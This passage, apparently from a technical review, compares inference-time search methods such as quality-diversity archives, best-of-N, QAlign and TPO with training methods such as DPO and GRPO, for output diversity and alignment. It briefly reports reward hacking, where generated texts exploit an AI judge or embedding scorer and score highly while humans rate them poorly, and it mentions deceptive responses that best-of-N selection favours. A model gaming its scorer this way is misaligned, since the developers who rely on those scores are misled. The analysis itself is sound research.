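| Fixed examples in random order | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% | 67% |
| Examples from all earlier outputs | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% | 60% |
| Examples from the 100 best outputs | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |

QDAIF and the fixed prompt did equally well by this measure, and people gave the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher ratings. Each method had only 15 texts, so small differences mean little. The study also picked each method's texts from different parts of the archive, so the fixed prompt benefited from the sorting without using the search. A developer could therefore start by sampling many responses from one good prompt and sorting them into an archive, then run an evolutionary search only if some cells still lack good text.

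Judgments of a text's category were fairly reliable. Across the whole study, the AI's category matched an annotator's 73% of the time, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same category, the AI matched them 82% of the time, rising to 95% when that category wasn't neutral. Quality was harder to judge, and two annotators' scores differed by 0.9 points on average and by two or three points in a fifth of cases.

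The AI's quality score rose with human ratings over most of its range, but the two were no longer correlated between 0.995 and 1, where Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Another sign of it appeared when they started QDAIF without handwritten examples. The automatic QD scores were comparable to those of ordinary QDAIF, but the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383.

They also tried replacing the judge with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure their similarity. They scored each text's quality by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts ended up as near-copies of that phrase. In four paired comparisons, human quality ratings averaged 1.9 with the embedding model and 3.2 with AI feedback. The team bases its claim that pre-trained surrogate scorers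 are more prone to reward hacking on these results, but each set contained only five texts.

### Poems with a chosen form and tone

Bradley and colleagues also ran a version of QDAIF that uses GPT-4 and does not need token probabilities. GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different form and tone, rated the result from 1 to 10, and picked its form and tone labels from a list. Five forms, such as haiku and limerick, and five tones gave 25 cells, so the maximum QD score was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130. Asking for 200 poems without guidance scored 76, and rewriting the same seed poem each time scored 99.

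QDAIF still left some cells empty, including those for limericks. The team fixed this by naming a random form and tone in each rewriting request. But asking for a new poem with a random form and tone, instead of rewriting a stored one, gave a similar QD score. When a prompt can name the desired kind, a developer can ask for each kind directly and use best-of-N within each cell, which would be best-of-8 for 25 cells and 200 responses. Evolution is more likely to be worth using when the model can't write a given kind on request, or when new responses should develop ideas from earlier ones.

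Later researchers have kept the archive but changed how the search varies responses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, make small random changes to about 32,000 numbers that a frozen model processes as if they were extra words in its prompt. They report that, in their own tests on code and creative writing, the method filled 46% more cells than QDAIF and achieved a 41% higher QD score. The full method needs access to the model's internals, which closed services do not provide.

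### How post-training narrows output

Even without any search, post-trained models often give much the same response to a request every time, a problem researchers call mode collapse. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of several open-ended user requests. They counted how many responses differed in meaning and used a reward model to score their quality.

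| Model | Different responses out of 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

They use these figures to describe the base model as 3.15 times as diverse and the post-trained model's quality as 5.95 times as high. The diversity ratio makes sense, although some of the base model's variety may come from irrelevant responses. The quality ratio has no clear meaning, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.56.

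People's preferences may cause part of the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters favour typical text and model the learned reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π_ref is the base model, and α measures how much raters favour text that it finds probable. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

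π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution in the same way as a lower temperature. Suppose three equally good responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find a response more helpful when it was more probable under a base model, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This supports the hypothesis, but equally correct responses may differ in usefulness. Predictable text may be easier to read, for example, in which case some of the preference is not a bias.

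*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data. Preference training reduces variety more consistently. Some narrowing also occurs within every response as it grows, because earlier words limit what can follow. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) separated this effect from that of post-training by replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens. In both base and post-trained models, the number of plausible continuations jumped, then shrank again as the model kept writing. Post-training adds to this narrowing by concentrating probability near the start of the response.

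### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs only a prompt. The user asks the model for, say, five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells it to sample from the full distribution. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask for responses with probabilities below 0.10. At five responses per call, getting 50 takes ten calls.

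In theory, asking for one joke brings out the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution brings out jokes closer to the range the model learned before post-training. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution of US states, its probabilities, averaged over ten runs, had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. When asked directly, models kept naming California and Texas. In creative writing, asking for a distribution produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, improved human ratings by 25.7%, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

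The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range after 100 answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. With a different prompt format, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from generating several answers in one call, where the earlier answers are part of the model's input.

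The number of answers per call also needs testing, because Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality drops if it is too high. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) used eight stories per call and found that each was only a single sentence when the prompt gave no target length.

### Letting a base model write some of the words

Wang and colleagues' method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), runs a base model and its post-trained version together. A rule called a router determines which model supplies each token. The best version uses two checks.

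1. If the post-trained model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting, use the post-trained model.
2. Otherwise, use the base model if its most probable token has a probability below γ, and the post-trained model if not.

The developer sets this γ, a threshold unrelated to the exponent above. Suppose it is 0.4 and the text so far is "This summer, visit". The base model's top choice might be "Hawaii" at 15%, which is below the threshold, so the base model picks the destination. If it picks "the Grand", it may then give "Canyon" 95%, so the post-trained model picks the next word. With a higher threshold, the base model picks more of the words. BACo switches models only between whole words.

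Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality over a range of settings and measured the area under each method's curve. BACo's area averaged 0.403 across 22 pairs of measures and three datasets. The best competing method, an earlier one that inserts some of the post-trained model's words into a base model's text, averaged 0.261. On one dataset, a router that chose between the models at random scored 0.451, close to the best router's 0.474, but much of its extra variety was in wording rather than meaning. Combining two post-trained models brought almost no benefit.

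Four annotators also compared BACo with the post-trained model. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied responses, they judged BACo's sets of responses more diverse in 79.0% of comparisons and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the post-trained model. The reward model had scored the two almost equally, at 5.85 and 5.93 respectively. Readers may penalize formulaic responses more than the reward model does.

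BACo needs the weights of both models and enough memory to run them together, so it won't work with most commercial services. At high thresholds it sometimes ends a response too early, which software can detect by checking the response's length. It also relies on the base model most at the beginning of a response, where a refusal would usually start. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the usual content filters. A developer should also test refusals separately at the chosen threshold.

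### Training for variety

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the model's weights instead. Their method, Darling, builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Darling first multiplies each response's reward by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier.

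Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". The rewards are invented.

| Joke | Reward | Share that differ | Adjusted reward | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug pun 1 | 0.90 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.07 |
| Bug pun 2 | 0.80 | 2/3 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Different joke | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.17 |
| Poor joke | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.23 |

With ordinary GRPO, training would favour the first pun most. Darling favours the different joke, while the poor one still loses probability.

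The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and the number of distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| After Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| After Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

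Darling kept responses varied and raised their quality more than GRPO did. Li and colleagues think rewarding different responses makes the model explore more during training. However, they trained Darling's classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's original classifier, so the training reward and the diversity measure are closely related.

One of their examples shows a possible side effect. A user asked for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and said there was no need for the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but followed every name with a long justification. Its answers were more varied but arguably followed the user's instructions less closely, so instruction-following needs to be tested separately, as it did with URIAL's prompt.

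Vector Policy Optimization changes the reward, training responses to specialise in different rewards, while *EliteReplay* (2026) uses quality-diversity search during training. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model to write a short text that is given to a frozen model as inspiration. Out of 64 responses per prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the responding model directly, one of which was Darling. The comparison favours creative priming because only its reward included novelty, measured as distance from a reference set of responses. The text-writing model also increased the number of distinct responses 4.5 to 10 times for four commercial models it had not seen in training.

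### Finding varied test prompts

An archive can also store requests for testing a model. If the model answers a shop's customers, one axis might be the subject of the request and the other how clearly the customer explains it. The search would then keep the most useful test for each combination of subject and clarity. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites in a similar way to evolve training problems that are challenging but solvable.

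A useful test is one that the model passes only some of the time. One way to score usefulness is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts the model passes. The score is 0.25 when the model passes half the time, 0.09 when it passes nine times in ten, and zero when it always passes. But an ambiguous question can also produce a pass rate of 50%, so a person or an exact checker has to confirm that each stored test is valid. Tests that the model always fails are worth keeping in a separate list, since they may reveal its worst faults.

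The share of failed cells doesn't estimate how often users will see a failure, because the search looked for difficult tests and gave rare kinds of request the same space as common ones. A model that fails the stored test in 30 of 50 cells won't necessarily fail on 60% of real requests.

### What the evidence means for alignment

Most of these experiments concern stories, poems, jokes and suggestions, where variety is valuable in itself. The case for variety is weaker in alignment. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that responses become less varied in both book reviews and code. This can hide real differences of opinion in the reviews, but it can help in code because models more often write efficient programs. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings was not enough to prevent the loss of variety in the paper's tests.

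On a disputed question, the aim is usually to represent people's views fairly, and more variety is not always fairer. An archive gives an opinion held by 2% of people the same single cell as one held by 60%. The opinions about vegetables that QDAIF generated covered a wide range of sentiment, but nobody tested whether they matched any group's views. Verbalized Sampling comes closer to representing real people, since its simulated donations were distributed much more like real ones than those from direct prompting. The match between its answers about US states and training text is weaker evidence, because web text does not represent the public.

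Increasing variety can also make responses less safe or accurate. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of either with Verbalized Sampling. BACo produced more varied responses than its post-trained model at the same accuracy on GSM8K and the same compliance on IFEval. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few tests and don't show that a more varied assistant treats its users better.

### Choosing the axes and filling the cells

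The search varies responses only in the qualities that the axes measure. When Bradley and colleagues used "hero spy" and "hero politician" as the two ends of an axis, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. They suggest asking a language model for axes that people would care about. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), which does this for robots, found that it is easy to get an axis that seems relevant but hard to get one that produces useful variety. On disputed questions, an axis from "for" to "against" leaves out anyone who rejects the choice, so people with different views should help choose the axes.

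An archive can also grow without covering a wider range of ideas. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, the archive kept growing, but the average difference in meaning changed little after about 100 evaluations. This is probably because a language model judged which entries were new, and it accepted entries that were distinct but within the range already covered. To check that range, people can sort a sample of stored responses into groups without seeing the cell labels.

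A cell stores the best response found, which may still be bad. Setting a minimum quality prevents the system from showing such responses, and leaving a cell empty is better than presenting a bad argument as the best case for a position. With a minimum of 0.6, the city-charge archive would lose its "strongly for" opinion and have two empty cells.

The archive protects against scorer bias that affects a whole style equally. If a scorer takes 0.2 off every poem in a certain style, the best poem in that style still gets its own cell, as long as the scorer can tell good from bad within the style. Setting a minimum quality score removes some of this protection, because the bias can push good poems below the minimum. Random errors accumulate, because a response with one lucky score can stay in its cell for the rest of the search. Guo and colleagues therefore rescore stored responses from time to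 time.

A search of 2,000 iterations costs about $19 with GPT-6 Sol, or about $1 with GPT-6 Luna, if each iteration uses one call to write a response (0.7 cents with Sol, as worked out earlier) and two calls that each read 600 tokens to score it. That is reasonable for a set of tests that a team will use for months, but too expensive and slow for a single chat reply. Verbalized Sampling is better for chat because it adds little cost beyond the extra answers.

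### Choosing one response from the set

If the system always returns the stored response with the highest score, the variety is lost. In the city-charge example, it would always return the argument against the charge. The final choice should use information that the scorer lacked. The simplest source is the user, who can pick from four or five responses or ask for more like one of them. If the system has information about the user, such as a preferred tone, it can return the response from the matching cell.

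If the system can show only one response, a separate judge can compare the stored ones. On a disputed question, the model can instead use the stored arguments to write a single answer that sets out the main positions. Someone then has to check that the answer includes each position and describes it in a way its supporters would accept.

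## Comparing the gains with those of training

A developer who can change a model's weights has to decide whether training would help more than a better prompt, a revision loop or a search. Many published comparisons can't show which helps more because they change several things at once. URIAL's base models were compared with chat models whose vendors had far more training data, and CRITIC ran on much stronger models than the GPT-2 versions used for the PPO and Quark results.

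### What to hold equal

Search and training should start from the same model and use the same information about what people want, such as one reward model or the preference data behind it. They should also use the same total computation, and the final judge should be one that neither method optimised against. It helps to run the search on the trained model as well, because comparing search on the original model with a single answer from the trained model doesn't show whether doing both would be better.

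Computation is the hardest of these to equalise, because a developer pays for training once and for search on every query. The two cost the same after Q queries:

Q = training cost / extra cost per query

Suppose training costs $20,000 and generating a response costs $0.002. Best-of-16 generates 15 more responses per query than a trained model that answers once, which adds $0.03 per query, so the extra cost matches the cost of training after about 670,000 queries. A service with 10,000 queries a day would reach this break-even point in 67 days. If scoring a response costs half as much as generating it, the extra cost rises to $0.046 per query and the break-even point falls to about 435,000 queries.

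The formula assumes that both methods give equally good responses and that the trained model stays in use long enough. A developer who serves 10,000 queries a day and switches to a new base model every two months would have to train again before reaching 670,000 queries.

### One reward model, optimised in two ways

The classic comparison is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the team used to train smaller proxy reward models. Best-of-N and PPO then started from the same language model and optimised against the same proxies. The gold model, which neither method had access to, graded the results.

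With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R followed two different curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

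Measured by KL divergence, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N before the gold reward peaked. But KL divergence counts every change in the distribution, including changes that affect neither reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

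That is some evidence for training, but the experiment did not equalise computation across methods and mostly used default PPO settings. Unlike people, the gold model also labelled every pair consistently.

A shortage of preference data limits both approaches. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

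√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula fitted both best-of-N and policy tilting, which reweights the model's responses by reward. Once log M is the smaller term, optimising harder brings no further gain and may do harm. Taken literally, the formula also implies that doubling a gain limited by 10,000 comparisons would take 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, comparisons. A developer with too little preference data therefore can't solve the problem by switching from search to training.

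### QAlign and DPO with equal computation

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison. Its method, QAlign, samples from π*, the target distribution that RLHF and DPO approximate by training. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes a long series of random changes and accepts or rejects each one.

1. Sample a response from the frozen model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position and have the model write a new ending.
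3. Score the new response. Accept it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new), where L is the length in tokens. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Return the most common answer in the series or, for open-ended text, the response most similar to the others.

For example, if β = 0.5 and the new response scores 0.5 lower than the current one and has 250 tokens instead of 200, QAlign accepts it with probability e⁻¹ × 0.8, or about 29%. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the formula, so QAlign doesn't need log-probabilities, but the software must let the model continue from the beginning of an existing response. Increasing N in best-of-N makes the selection rely more on the reward, while running QAlign for more steps brings its output closer to a fixed target distribution.

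The test used Tülu 3, an open family of models that includes an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, a DPO model trained from it and a reward model trained on the same preference data. Every method had 1,024 responses per question. The table gives the percentage correct, and "vote" means the most common answer.

| Test | SFT, best-of-N | SFT, vote | SFT, QAlign | DPO, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
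| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Faria and Smith conclude that QAlign outperforms DPO. QAlign had the higher average, but DPO was slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Without TruthfulQA, the two are effectively tied, averaging 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for DPO. Best-of-N did worse than a plain vote on four tests, probably because 1,024 samples were far too many for this reward model. Nobody ran QAlign on the DPO model, so the results don't show whether combining the two methods would add their gains together.

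The DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If a response has 500 tokens, each token takes two operations per parameter, and each QAlign step rewrites half the response on average, then QAlign uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per question, excluding scoring. At that rate, it matches the training computation after roughly 4,300 questions. QAlign is also slow because each step starts from the previous one's result.

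### Written advice from a reward model

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) combines best-of-N with a revision loop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. The model writes five responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and explains why one is better.
3. The model turns this explanation into suggestions for improvement.
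4. Following the suggestions, the model writes five new responses. The reward model scores them, and the system adds them to the pool.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 once, then returns the highest-scoring response in the pool.

The team started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO on pairs of its own responses, chosen by the reward model that guided TPO.

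| Test | SFT | DPO | SFT with TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8 | 23.1 | 40.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 27.8 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 44.1 | 50.4 | 69.7 |
| XSTest (correct refusals and answers) | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| MATH-500 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 71.2 |

TPO led DPO by 17.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.7 after adjusting for length, so most of that lead probably came from longer answers. The Arena-Hard figures are not adjusted for length. The gain in mathematics is more convincing because each answer is either right or wrong. TPO also did better on two other tests, but the scores came from the reward model that both methods had optimised, so the scores are weak evidence of better responses.

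The computation was also unequal, because TPO generated 15 responses and two rounds of critiques for each query, while the DPO model generated one response. A fairer comparison would have given the DPO model best-of-15 or more. In a comparison with best-of-N on the frozen model, GPT-4 preferred TPO's responses in 65.2% of cases at N = 30 and 57.5% at N = 60. TPO also improved Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, from 59.0 to 69.5 on Arena-Hard and from 66.4 to 71.6 on MATH-500.

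Li and colleagues estimate that the DPO training took 72,840 quadrillion operations and that TPO takes 9.3 quadrillion per query. They call TPO's computation negligible, which is fair for a single query, but about 7,800 queries would take as much computation as the DPO training. A service with 10,000 queries a day would pass that number on its first day.

TPO also requires a model that can revise its responses using its own suggestions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward fell with each round, so using a smaller model may not be a workable way to save compute.

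### Newer comparisons with DPO

Guided decoding can beat an unsteered model and still lose badly to a trained one. *LLMdoctor* (2026) compared several methods with DPO on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half a win. ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model at every token, scored 26.2% against DPO, although it had done well against a model that always chose the most probable token. Two other methods scored 33.4% and 41.6%. GenARM scored 52.3%, about level with DPO. Its reward model learns to score each next token, so part of its advantage over the other methods may come from having a scorer suited to unfinished text. The paper reports that its own method beats DPO.

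*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces numerical scores with pairwise preferences. A group may prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent. The paper's method, Best-of-Nash, compares every pair among N samples and gives each response a probability of being chosen. With these probabilities, none of the N would beat the system's choice more than half the time, according to the preference model. In the cycle, if every preference is equally strong, each response gets a probability of one third.

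Hosseini and colleagues report that this matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TLDR, a summarisation dataset. They do not claim the same for their other two datasets.

The theorem's guarantee is weak because its error bound includes a coverage term that can be very large. This term multiplies the preference model's error, ε, and equals 1 divided by the probability of the frozen model's rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires about 12 million samples, and its error bound is far larger than the maximum possible error. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

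### Whether search can only select

One argument for training is that search can only pick from what the frozen model already writes, while training can make new responses likely. A common reply is that reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own samples, so it may mostly strengthen the model's existing preferences. If so, a better sampling procedure should give the same gain without training.

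Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole responses from a base model in proportion to their probability raised to a power α. This differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose opening A leads to one response with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, A gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12. An equivalent temperature setting squares each opening's total probability, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very likely response over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

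Karan and Du's sampler rewrites the endings of responses as QAlign does, but it uses the model's own probabilities instead of a reward. They report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and did better on HumanEval, a programming test, without the loss of variety that such training usually causes. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the method also improves a model already trained with GRPO, though by less than it improves a model without that training.

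The result has not held up on harder problems. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that power sampling sometimes rivalled reinforcement learning for models with 3 billion parameters on easier maths. But for a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems from AIME and HMMT, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers did best.

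In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the training had changed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested several ways of recovering the gain on 120 AIME problems. The last column of the table counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

| Method | One attempt | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
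| Base model, power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with some tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. This resembles the results with URIAL, where the right opening brought out abilities that the base model already had. Running both models together recovered 90.5%. The system used the trained model's token whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and otherwise sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The gain therefore depends on few tokens, but the system still needs the trained model to choose them.

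Full power sampling did no better than always choosing the most probable token. It also raised the share of long responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On the easier MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points but solved fewer distinct problems over eight attempts than ordinary sampling (400 versus 408). It mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

Selection looks much stronger with an exact checker. The base model solved 30.0% of the AIME problems in 16 attempts, compared with 19.3% for the trained model in one attempt. But the trained model solved 40.0% in 16 attempts, so training still helped when both models had the same number of attempts. Power sampling failed here even though the base model could produce many right answers, because a response's probability is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

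The claim that search only selects among the model's own responses therefore holds for best-of-N with a fixed prompt, where coverage sets the practical limit. It does not apply to tools, which add new information to the prompt, as CRITIC's web searches did. It partly applies to revision without outside information, since the model can reconsider what it knows but learns no new facts.

Training can also add new information if people write examples containing facts or methods that the model lacks. Reinforcement learning adds less information per response, often only whether the answer was correct, but it can build on earlier progress. Once an update makes a useful first step more common, the next round of samples includes more attempts at the second step.

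### Putting search results into the weights

A developer can avoid paying for search on every query by using it to produce training data instead. In best-of-N distillation, the system samples N responses to each training prompt, keeps the best and trains the model to produce similar responses. BoNBoN is one such method. For 100,000 prompts and N = 16, generating the data would cost $3,200 at $0.002 per response. The trained model then needs only one sample per query.

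Distillation copies the reward model's mistakes along with its good choices. If a model has learned to reproduce best-of-8 exactly, taking the best of eight of its responses is the same as best-of-64 on the original model. In the invented example with deceptive responses, that would lower the true value from 0.82 to 0.52. After distillation, the developer should therefore test again which N works best, starting from 1.

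Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes training data by revision. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. After one or more rounds, the model is trained to give the revised answer directly. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices are used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

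The first stage is intrinsic self-correction, which often failed on reasoning problems. It is more promising here because it is probably easier to notice that an answer helps someone make a weapon than to find a mistake in a proof. Developers can also discard bad revisions before training, while revision at inference time has to return something to the user.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, does something similar with a long prompt that contains the text of a safety policy. A model reasons about how the policy applies to a request and answers, and a second model filters the results for compliance. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that passed the filter, followed by reinforcement learning. The finished model can recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. This combines training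 with inference-time computation, since the model learns the rules in training but uses extra tokens to apply them to each request. Changing the policy may require more training, whereas a developer can change a policy in the prompt in minutes.

### Training a model for later search

If a system will always choose among several responses, the model with the highest average quality may not be the best one to use. Suppose model A always writes responses worth 0.6, while model B writes responses worth 0.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.55. But if a perfect scorer picks the best of four responses, B averages 0.86 and A still gets 0.6.

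InfAlign (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the training reward to suit the selection step. It first converts each reward to a percentile, u, among the original model's responses. For best-of-N, it then applies an exponential function, so differences near the top count for more. With exp(5u), moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile adds about seven times as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 60th. It then trains the model on the adjusted reward, using ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also trains a model for a known selection step, and contrasts this with BoNBoN, which trains a model to work without one.

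Vector Policy Optimization (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains for variety instead of changing a single score. It uses tasks whose reward has several parts, such as the separate test cases for a program.

1. The model writes three answers within one response, so it can make later answers different from earlier ones.
2. Software scores every answer on each part of the reward.
3. The system draws random weights for the parts and finds the best answer under those weights. It repeats this for many draws and averages the winning scores.
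4. Reinforcement learning makes sets of answers with a high average more likely.

Suppose a set contains two identical answers that each score 0.7 on both parts of a reward. The set is worth 0.7 under any weights. A second set contains one answer that scores 1 and 0.3 and another that scores 0.3 and 1. Each answer is worth only 0.65 under equal weights, but the set is worth 0.825 on average across weights, because one of the two does well under almost any weights. VPO therefore rewards the second set more, while ordinary training would reward the first more. Darling also trains for variety, but it rewards differences in meaning.

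The next table gives the average reward of the best of 30 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Best-of-k training" trains the model to make the best of several answers score as high as possible under one fixed reward.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Best-of-k training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Chains of clues | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
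| Calling software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks and beat best-of-k training on three. Giving GRPO three times as many training samples on the first task did not close the gap. In the mazes, however, the untrained model did best. GRPO's score there was 0.432 whether it gave 3, 5, 10 or 30 answers, so it had almost stopped producing different routes. The selection in these tests used the true reward, and a system that has to choose with an imperfect reward model would gain less.

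On LiveCodeBench, the GRPO model did better with a single attempt, but the VPO model overtook it with more attempts. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search on 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding solutions over 200 iterations, while the GRPO model soon levelled off. On UltraFeedback, where the reward model rated five aspects of general responses, VPO did no better than ordinary training because the five ratings nearly always agreed. UltraFeedback is the test most like everyday alignment, so VPO currently looks more useful for search on coding and reasoning tasks than for making a chatbot better liked.

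### What the scores leave out

Developers can change prompts and selection rules quickly, which can improve or worsen a model's behavior. Training takes longer because it needs data, computation and a new round of tests, so testers have more time to find faults before release.

Rules in a prompt are also easier to inspect than weights. A reviewer can read the complete prompt, see which tool result led to a revision or check why a selection rule rejected a response. Developers have to infer trained behaviour from tests because there is no such text to review. But a readable rule can still produce unpredictable behaviour, as Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post did.

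Training usually gives the fastest responses, because the model can generate just one answer, and methods whose steps run one after another give the slowest. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the delay of MCMC power sampling impractical for deployment and proposes a method that develops many candidates at once and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. Developers should still measure the slowest responses as well as the average, because some users may wait a long time even when the average is low.

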